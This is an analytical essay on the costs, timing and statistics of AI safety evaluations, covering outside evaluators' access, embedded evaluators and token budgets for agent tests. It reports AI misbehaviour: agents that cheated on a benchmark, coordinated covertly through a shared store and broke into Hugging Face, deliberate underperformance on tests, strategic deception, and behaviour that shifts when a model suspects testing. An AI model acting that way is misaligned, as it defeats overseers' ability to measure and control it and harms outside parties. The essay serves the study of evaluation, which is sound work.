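If a training run has 40 checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. Keeping that chance to 5% over the whole run would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.13% per check. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so their errors probably coincide to some extent, which would make the true chance lower than 87%. At a 5% rate, the expected number of false alarms is two whether or not the errors coincide.

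A stricter threshold also misses more flaws. Suppose that scores for sound and flawed models follow bell curves of equal width, and that a check catches 80% of flaws at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the developer raises the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 0.13%, the check catches only about 30%. Repetition makes up for some of this, because later checks can still catch a flaw that persists. If 20 independent checks remain, at least one will almost certainly catch it. But if the check has a blind spot for that flaw, all 20 will miss it.

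Confirming an alarm with a different test is often better than raising the threshold. If the second test also has a 5% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the first's, both will wrongly flag a sound checkpoint only 0.25% of the time. Over 40 checks, the chance of a confirmed false alarm is about 10%. If each test catches 80% of flaws, both will catch 64%, a much smaller loss than under the stricter threshold. The developer needs to run the second test only when the first raises an alarm, about twice in the whole run for a sound model.

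How strict the developer has to be depends on what happens after an alarm. If someone spends four hours reading transcripts after each one, two false alarms cost $1,600 and the 87% is no problem. If every alarm halted a large training run, staff would probably soon demand a higher threshold or start ignoring the alarms. A metric can also stop being informative if developers use it as a training target.

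### Testing every checkpoint

Testing many checkpoints of a model also multiplies the cost. The research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of 16 language models, with 154 checkpoints for each so that others could study how models change during training. Testing them all means testing 2,464 models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a finding by Perlitz and colleagues that evaluating checkpoints this way can cost more than training the model. This is mainly a problem for small models, since training a leading one costs tens of millions of dollars or more.

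An automated audit of 2,100 conversations costs about $3,400, as estimated earlier, so auditing 40 checkpoints would cost $136,000 and auditing 154 would cost about $524,000. A large developer can afford either, but its experts could not read the results. It makes sense to run a cheap test on every checkpoint and a full audit on the few that look suspicious. If the cheap test raised two false alarms on a sound model, the developer would need three full audits, including one of the final version, at a total cost of about $10,000.

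Perlitz and colleagues used this coarse-to-fine approach in Flash-HELM, a cheaper version of HELM, a large benchmark that had cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. Flash-HELM tests all models roughly, then uses more computing on the leading candidates. They found that it produced nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing.

Such savings don't extend to a search for rare faults. Ranking models requires only enough questions to distinguish their average performance. If a developer cut an audit from 2,100 conversations to 21, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of conversations would have only a 19% chance of appearing, whereas the full audit would almost certainly reveal it. The coarse stage of a safety check therefore has to examine a lot of material cheaply, as a probe or a text search can, rather than examine a smaller sample.

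Anthropic worked this way when it searched for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet during tests and broken into other organisations' systems. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan checked about 481 million transcripts, including some from training, for signs of internet access such as public addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

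An earlier, much narrower search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed internet access was possible. It missed a set that also had access, and one of the four incidents was in that set. The careful second stage can't recover transcripts that the first stage leaves out, so the first stage should have a high detection rate even if that means many false alarms.

### Changes to training and to releases

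Anthropic states that it sometimes corrected training problems it found by monitoring features in Mythos Preview, but never used the feature readings themselves as a training signal. It doesn't list the corrections. Such a correction can be small. For the missing deletion tool, engineers would only have to supply the tool or drop the task.

No published case shows that a white-box reading delayed, restricted or stopped a release. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 although the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. With Mythos Preview, it considered a 29% level of suspicion of being tested low enough that, together with its other evidence, it understood the model's behaviour reasonably comprehensively. It later released Mythos 5.2 with a level of 43% on a measure that counts only suspicion that affected a choice. Anthropic has apparently not set a level of suspicion at which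 it would hold a model back.

A noisy reading can justify correcting a training task even when it is too weak to justify holding a release, partly because the correction costs less. With the invented figures used earlier, holding a release costs $100 million and a serious flaw costs $2 billion, so a developer should hold the model only if the chance of a flaw is above 5%. If correcting a training task costs $100,000, the correction is worthwhile when it removes a flaw that had more than a 0.005% chance of reaching the finished model.

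## Outside evaluators with days or weeks before a release

Outside evaluators usually arrive too late for the easy corrections a developer can make during training. Until recently, they often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo tests models for scheming, which means covertly working against their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. METR, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test unreleased models. Nearly all outside evaluators depend on the developer for access, and the developer decides when it begins.

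### How long outsiders have had

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published access times up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and the author spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong, but most quote a system card or an evaluator's own report. The last column below is calculated from those dates and, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.5, from the dates in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which lists its assessments.

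| Model and release | Evaluator | Access or testing | Time left before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before launch; access time not stated | Not stated |
| o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | METR | September 3 to 9 | 3 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | Not stated |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | Not stated |
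| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Not stated |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR | July 10 to first results on August 1 | 6 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | UK AISI | Access from September 22 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | November 4 to first results on November 14 | About 4 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from November 13 | About 4 days |
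| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, April 23, 2026 | SecureBio | April 2 to 9 | 14 days |

Charnock and colleagues also report that UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5.

Evaluators can have access to a model for more days than they spend working on it. The eight days with Opus 4.5 included a weekend, which left six working days. CAISI had a one-week window with the same model, and the system card mentions only "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming" within it. The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days. In early 2024 Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some groups worked on it full-time, but others spent only one to three days a week on it.

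The time left after testing matters as much as the time spent testing. With three to six days left, a developer can probably tighten a filter or change the model's standing instructions, but it can hardly retrain the model, test it again and keep the launch date. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before the release, so a finding could have led to a larger fix.

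Some of these evaluators never saw the version that shipped. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. With access to both, evaluators can start early and then check whether their findings still hold on the candidates.

Access periods may have become shorter since then. Some testers told the news outlet Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

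### What fits into three days, a week and four weeks

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result in one tier triggers the next. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking the results and writing the report. Manual work, such as developing new attacks and examining individual successes and failures, also takes one or two weeks. Full red-teaming by experts can take several weeks, particularly if the institute also measures how much the model helps people with a dangerous task.

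In three working days, evaluators can run ready-made tests but hardly have time to check them properly. In a week, they can also try to draw out abilities that the standard tests missed. In four weeks, they can build a test for something unexpected, rerun it if it fails, and ask the developer questions.

Evaluators can do more in a short window if they prepare beforehand. UK AISI designs and approves its experiments and drafts the report in advance, leaving only the results to add once it has access to the model. It can't prepare everything, because it has to adapt its prompts and tools to each model.

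Fixed tasks also take up a larger share of a short window. Suppose that evaluators need a day to connect their tools and a day to check and report their results. A window of three working days would leave one day for testing, while a window of 20 would leave 18. If five people spent all of that time reading transcripts at ten minutes each, they could read 240 in the short window and 4,320 in the long one. In the short window, they could read less than an eighth of the transcripts from an automated audit of 2,100 conversations.

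Deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation period. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can read the probability of each possible next word can calculate the probability of that exact answer in a single pass through the model. This works only for wording that the evaluator has thought of, but it leaves more time for other questions.

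Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, ten days before the launch, though Apollo has indicated that it had less time to test than those dates suggest. Anthropic's system card for the model reports that Apollo found no clear-cut case of severe misalignment in its preliminary tests, but that the model's output often included remarks that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it would learn little without substantial new experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop, so it declined to give any formal assessment.

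That was a sensible response to a bad situation, since a clean result based on weak evidence could have misled people. But it gave Anthropic no reason to delay Opus 4.6, which it released on February 5. METR dates its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the model to March 12, five weeks after the release.

### Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4

Nine months earlier, Apollo had reached a much clearer conclusion about an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. It tested the snapshot for sabotage and deception and found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot internally or externally.

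Anthropic didn't release the snapshot. It said this early version was too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set up the conversation, and that it had not yet fixed this when Apollo ran its tests. Anthropic released a later version of Opus 4 on May 22, 2025.

It is hard to tell whether the warning changed anything. Developers rarely ship early snapshots unaltered, and Anthropic says it was going to fix the fault anyway. Apollo's list of assessments includes only the early snapshot, so its published verdict doesn't show how well the repair worked. Still, outside testing had its best chance of making a difference in this case, because the model was still changing, the evaluators found a large effect, and the company could respond by training the model further instead of cancelling a launch.

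### Why outside results seldom change a release

Outside reviewers also changed the procedure that OpenAI used to test gpt-oss, and government institutes found weaknesses that developers repaired before launch. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked biologists and other experts to try their own scenarios on a version that answers any request, and it included their judgements in its deployment assessment. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and expected the company to revise the public text accordingly. None of these accounts describes a developer that changed a release date or withheld a model because of an outsider's result.

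Apollo's list has 16 entries, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the findings are worrying. Apollo saw signs that a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately performed badly on tests, and found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than the human baseline. Both models were still released. But developers usually publish a system card only when they release a model, so a list based on system cards would probably omit any model whose release an outside evaluator had blocked.

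The decision rule suggests another reason for the rarity. Outside audits are usually done in addition to the developer's own. Using the same invented figures as before, suppose the developer's audit catches 80% of flawed models and has not flagged this one. The chance of a serious flaw is now about 0.4%. An outside team with only a few days catches 30% of flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If this team flags the model, the chance of a flaw rises to only about 2.5%. The expected loss from shipping it is then about $50 million, half the cost of holding it, so the developer ships. A flag could change the decision only if the team wrongly flagged fewer than about 2.4% of sound models.

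With four weeks, the outside team might also catch 80% of flawed models. Its alarm would then be worth acting on because the expected loss from shipping would be about $129 million. But few flaws would remain for it to find, and the audit's value after subtracting the fee would justify only about eight hours of delay.

This calculation assumes that insiders catch 80% of flaws, and that outsiders are no more likely to miss the flaws insiders miss than any others. If the developer's staff share a blind spot, an outside audit is worth much more than they think. The result also depends on whose losses count. If a flawed model would cost society $10 billion, the four-week audit would justify a delay of about nine and a half days. A developer that considers only its own losses and trusts its own tests will tend to regard an outside audit as a formality.

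### Working on the developer's terms

Evaluators in 2026 complain about limited access as well as lack of time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that researchers often share a single access point with other testers, with a cap on how much text the model will process. They hit the cap quickly and can't finish large tests. Rising compute costs add to the problem.

A cap on tokens per minute can use up a short evaluation window by itself. A test that must run 300 million tokens through the model at a million tokens a minute takes five hours. If four groups share that capacity equally, each needs 20 hours. Raising the cap would use some of the developer's computing capacity, but it would save evaluators days that they couldn't save by preparing in advance.

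Companies give evaluators access voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios. He attributes both the short windows and the limited access to this dependence. OpenAI's published contract terms from November 2025 required assessors to submit publications for written approval and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. But an evaluator that also wants access to the next model has a reason to phrase its criticism gently, even if nobody asks it to.

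Developers also have complaints about outside evaluations. Anthropic said an early collaboration with METR required significant science and engineering support from the company. A person with knowledge of that work later blamed unusual circumstances, saying that Anthropic was rebuilding its systems while the evaluators needed a model that stayed online, and that both organisations kept changing their contacts. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". According to a second-hand account, an employee of a leading developer said outside evaluators were very slow and worse than the company's own staff at bringing out a model's abilities. This may be partly right, since insiders have more time and computing power and know the model better.

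Developers also have to consider leaks. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can read next-word probabilities may be able to work out details of the model's architecture. Someone who tests the safety filters learns how to bypass them, and evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

These risks can be estimated in dollars. If deeper access raised the chance of a $1 billion leak by a tenth of a percentage point, it would add $1 million to the expected cost of the audit, the same as eight hours of delay. Temporary accounts, work on the developer's premises and a permanent contact person would reduce the risk and the demands on staff. The objections are a poor reason to limit an evaluation to three days, though they do justify preparing access properly.

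### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what three outsiders could learn in six days. Two worked at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

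The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they had to attack a program through one specified weakness. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used the store this way, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the benchmark's scoring worked.

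OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation between June 26 and July 13. The agreement excluded similar behaviour in earlier training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for repair. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier proposed a much broader kind of inquiry to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, and acknowledged that it could take weeks or months.

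On the first visit, which lasted two days, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much fuller set, about 1,300 in total. A report written after the first visit would therefore have drawn on less than a quarter of the transcripts. METR says that each return visit substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report.

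METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. That is about 14 times the value of the labour on site, if three people worked eight hours on each of the six days (144 hours, worth about $29,000 at the $200 an hour assumed earlier). OpenAI also raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, one pass through all of them would take 2 hours 43 minutes at the lower limit and 16 minutes at the higher one.

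All this computing was for AI agents that read the transcripts, because three people could not read them all. The agents made mistakes that the investigators overlooked for some time. One agent omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

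The investigators could not question the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had already shut it down and restricted access to it. OpenAI therefore made the most important decision about that model before the outside findings came in. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR stands by its findings but admits, more openly than most evaluators do, that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some choices in drafting and editing.

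The incident also exposed a limit of ordinary pre-release testing. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated July 9, Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. When OpenAI searched for agents that had used the message board, it found 122 runs of Sol between July 7 and July 13. The findings are compatible because Apollo was comparing models and looking for something more extreme. But testing one model at a time could hardly show what a model would do among a thousand other agents. The research model was never meant for release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it.

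### Deeper access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators so that companies and regulators could specify more precisely the access they offer or demand.

| Level | Access to the model | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, written reasoning and versions without safety training | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
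| AL2 | Grey-box, including further training and next-word probabilities | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box, including activations and safety filters | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or cases where deployment depends on the result |

Evaluators also receive more information at each higher level, up to full internal test reports and detailed descriptions of the training data at AL3. The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice. Among the evaluations with exact dates in the earlier table, only METR's access to GPT-5 comes close to 20 days, so most fall short of even the lowest level.

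Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 readily achievable for the leading companies. They recommend AL3 for evaluations that a deployment decision depends on, but as of January they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. If they are right about what deployment decisions require, outside evaluators had never had enough access to make such a decision.

The best argument for deeper access is that models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the model's chain of thought, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An outsider with ordinary access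 can't edit the model's reasoning, so can't measure how much suspicion distorts the results. Apollo recommends that developers give outsiders the same kinds of access as their own evaluators, unless they can show that an alternative works equally well. If such tools had been ready, Apollo might have reached a verdict on Opus 4.6, though it would still have needed time to use them.

### Embedded evaluators and earlier testing

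In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies promised to give outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees, instead of a few days' access before each release. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with over 100 signatories, asks that these evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

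Companies had already tried parts of this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the risks from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16, with access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. In another exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A company can fix weaknesses like these without changing a release date.

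Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

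The first results appeared three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Readers outside the company must therefore take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic's own decision-makers can see the redacted evidence, so redactions weaken public accountability more than they weaken the audit's influence on a release.

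OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether its safeguards would detect this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

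Money is a minor obstacle. Six people each working 160 hours a month for four months would total 3,840 hours, which would cost $768,000 at the assumed rate. Six hours of delay would cost about as much, and the work adds no delay if it runs alongside development.

Lack of authority is a much larger obstacle. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no power that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by a government. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Gyges is right that METR can't force a delay, but an evaluator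 without that power can still persuade a company to repair a model, especially if the finding arrives early.

Testing during training is probably the most useful part of the new agreements for that purpose. METR will check OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. METR will choose its own priorities and can sample checkpoints during the run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may be less independent than an audit, but its findings will go straight to people who can change the model.

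Starting early also makes a long audit affordable. Using the original invented figures, and assuming no earlier audit by the developer, extending an audit from three days to four weeks would raise its detection rate from 30% to 80% and add $19 million to its value. That would cover the cost of delaying the release by about six more days, but the longer audit takes 25 more, so the developer would do better to give evaluators a checkpoint 25 days earlier.

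UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on such "proxy" models, though it says that how similar they must be to the final version is an open question. Evaluators would still need a few days with the final version to repeat the tests that raised concerns and check that later training had not introduced new faults.

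## The price of testing agents and what a small budget misses

Evaluators who get only days with a model increasingly spend that time testing it as an agent. An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A run, one attempt by one agent at one task, can last hours and use millions of tokens. Evaluators can save money by choosing fewer tasks, repeating them less often or cutting runs short, but they lose different information in each case.

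### The bill for nine benchmarks

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what testing agents costs. The team tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of about $1.84 each.

Costs varied widely around that average. Testing one agent on a set of data-analysis tasks cost $13 on average, while a set of web tasks cost more than $450. The researchers left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the web tests because they expected testing it to cost about $20,000.

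Much of the price depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. On the web tasks, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Higher reasoning settings also cost more, but they gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Money did buy speed. By running the tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once, the researchers cut the time from weeks to hours.

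Most of this bill paid for a single run per task, which is weak evidence because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs per task would raise the total to about $320,000. It cites a customer-service test in which success fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight attempts. If the agent had had the same 60% chance on every task, the second figure would have been less than 2%. The agent was therefore dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, which one run per task can't show.

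A score also leaves out how an agent failed. Web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that gives up and one that leaks a user's credit card details. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search the transcripts for these differences and found agents booking flights with the wrong card. A safety audit has to include this transcript review, which adds to the cost of the runs.

### Why agent tests shrink less than question lists

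Question-and-answer benchmarks are very repetitive. Researchers cut MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated scores to within about 2%. The Flash-HELM work showed that a developer can cut the cost of testing by a factor of 100 to 200 and get nearly the same ranking of models.

A statistical approach called item response theory explains why. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task, the information that the task gives about the agent's ability is proportional to

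p(1 − p).

p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. At 99% it is about 0.01, so a task that nearly all agents solve is about a twenty-fifth as useful as one that half of them solve. A list of 14,000 questions contains plenty at a useful difficulty, and many of those test the same thing.

Agent benchmarks usually have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, which limits how many can be removed. A 100-fold cut to a 50-task benchmark would leave less than one task. The agent must still run each remaining task in full, and the result depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

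*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and made testing roughly 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper. Hugging Face gives the range as 2 to 3.5. The best small tests ranked about 90% of agent pairs correctly, even when the agents had an unfamiliar scaffold. They were much worse at predicting actual scores, and the share of the variation in full scores they explained fell from 90% to 65% when the scaffold was new.

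A leaderboard only has to rank agents correctly, but a safety threshold depends on an agent's actual level of ability. Ndzomga's filter also drops the tasks that nearly every earlier agent failed, and a new dangerous ability would probably show up first on those tasks. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute ability and recommends a full test after a large jump in performance.

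Later methods save more when evaluators already have many results to compare with. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, predicted scores on a 500-task coding benchmark from 20 well-chosen tasks, with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. The method relied on transcripts and results from up to 107 systems that had already taken the test. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) reports an average error of 2.8 points from running just under 10% of a test suite for a commercial agent, compared with 4.4 points for tasks chosen at random. Such methods suit a familiar product that has been tested many times, but an institute that has just built its first test for a new danger lacks the earlier results they need.

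Adding tasks has limits too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and measured how reliably each ranked the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the scaffolds available, even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.1, because different scaffolds favour different models. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised reliability from 0.44 to 0.75, and a better choice of tests was projected to cut costs by up to 83%. Rankings of complete systems, with the scaffold fixed, were already very reliable. Those rankings may be enough for a developer choosing a product, but someone misusing a model can build a different scaffold.

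### What longer runs reveal

Evaluators usually set a token budget, which limits how much text an agent may read and write in one attempt. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* showed that the usual limits had become too low for hacking tests. The institute and the security company Irregular gave older and newer models much larger budgets, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at UK AISI. They also let the models condense their earlier work to keep track of it.

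Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. If B is the budget and B₀ a starting budget, the success rate is approximately

S(B) = S(B₀) + b × log₂(B / B₀),

where b is the gain from each doubling. Going from 1 million tokens to 2 million therefore helps about as much as going from 25 million to 50 million, which costs 25 times more. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

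UK AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Under the logarithmic rule, each doubling of the budget adds about 5.4 percentage points. If a developer had set its danger threshold at 20%, the model would reach it at about 14 million tokens, and any test with a smaller budget would place the model below the threshold.

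Even with the larger limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 short hacking tasks in UK AISI's suite would cost about $3,550.

The institute repeated the experiment in other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the budgets on five benchmarks, let models submit answers repeatedly, and compared the results with those at the largest budgets evaluators typically used.

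| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
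| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics result rests on only 12 problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. UK AISI's July 2026 summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports an improvement of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million. The institute suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack. An agent giving medical advice can't check its work this way.

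The July summary also reports a measurement that could change a safety decision. UK AISI estimates a model's 80% time horizon for hacking, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the leading models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of at least eight hours, only the test with the larger budget would trigger them.

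The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on a setting that costs a few thousand dollars to change. Small budgets also understate progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. UK AISI found that the time horizon grew about 60% faster over the past year when measured with the larger budget.

A budget of 50 million tokens may not be enough. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% on simulated network attacks when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 100 million, with no sign of a plateau. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) also found improvement up to 100 million tokens on four other benchmarks, though the gain from each tenfold increase eventually shrank. UK AISI now looks for the budget beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks, which seems a better rule than any fixed number.

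### Long runs take time as well as money

A 100-million-token run by Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80 and took around 10 hours, according to a UK AISI paper cited in Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes a later UK AISI figure of roughly $85. Some estimates for Mythos Preview run as high as $12,500 per attempt, but Crosley points out that they assume every token is billed at the output price. Most of an agent's tokens are input, which costs much less. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so $400 to $425 per attempt is more plausible.

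UK AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows almost in proportion to the time a person would need, and that a week of human work can take billions of tokens. At the speed and price of the Opus 4.6 run, a billion tokens would cost about $800 and take 100 hours. Delaying a release for that one run would cost $12.5 million at the $3 million a day assumed throughout.

Adding computers doesn't shorten a single long run, because each step depends on the last. Evaluators can instead split the budget among several shorter runs and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short runs did better than one long run on expert questions once the total budget passed about 219,000 tokens. On command-line tasks, the short runs began to do better only between 5 million and 10 million tokens, and for Claude Opus 4.6 they still did worse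 at 10 million. Splitting the budget saves time when each run is still long enough to finish the task, but an evaluator may not know beforehand how long that is.

An attack can also become cheaper after the audit. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold each year. If hacking follows the same trend, an attack that costs $1,000 in tokens during an audit might cost $100 to $200 a year later. An evaluator who spends only what a typical criminal would pay today may therefore clear a model that becomes dangerous while still on sale. Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, so the evaluator's own bill may keep growing.

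### The arithmetic of rare failures

A larger token budget shows what an agent can do when it tries hard. Finding out how often it does something harmful takes more runs. Suppose an agent fails at a rate r per run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing no failures in n runs drops to 5%. When that rate is small, it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 300 clean runs, an evaluator can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence.

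| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at an illustrative $10 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 |
| 2 in 1,000,000 | 1.5 million | $15 million |

If an agent fails once in 3,000 runs, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.6 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 if it had never failed. The evaluator would then need roughly 1,700 more runs without a failure to bring the bound back to 1 in 1,000.

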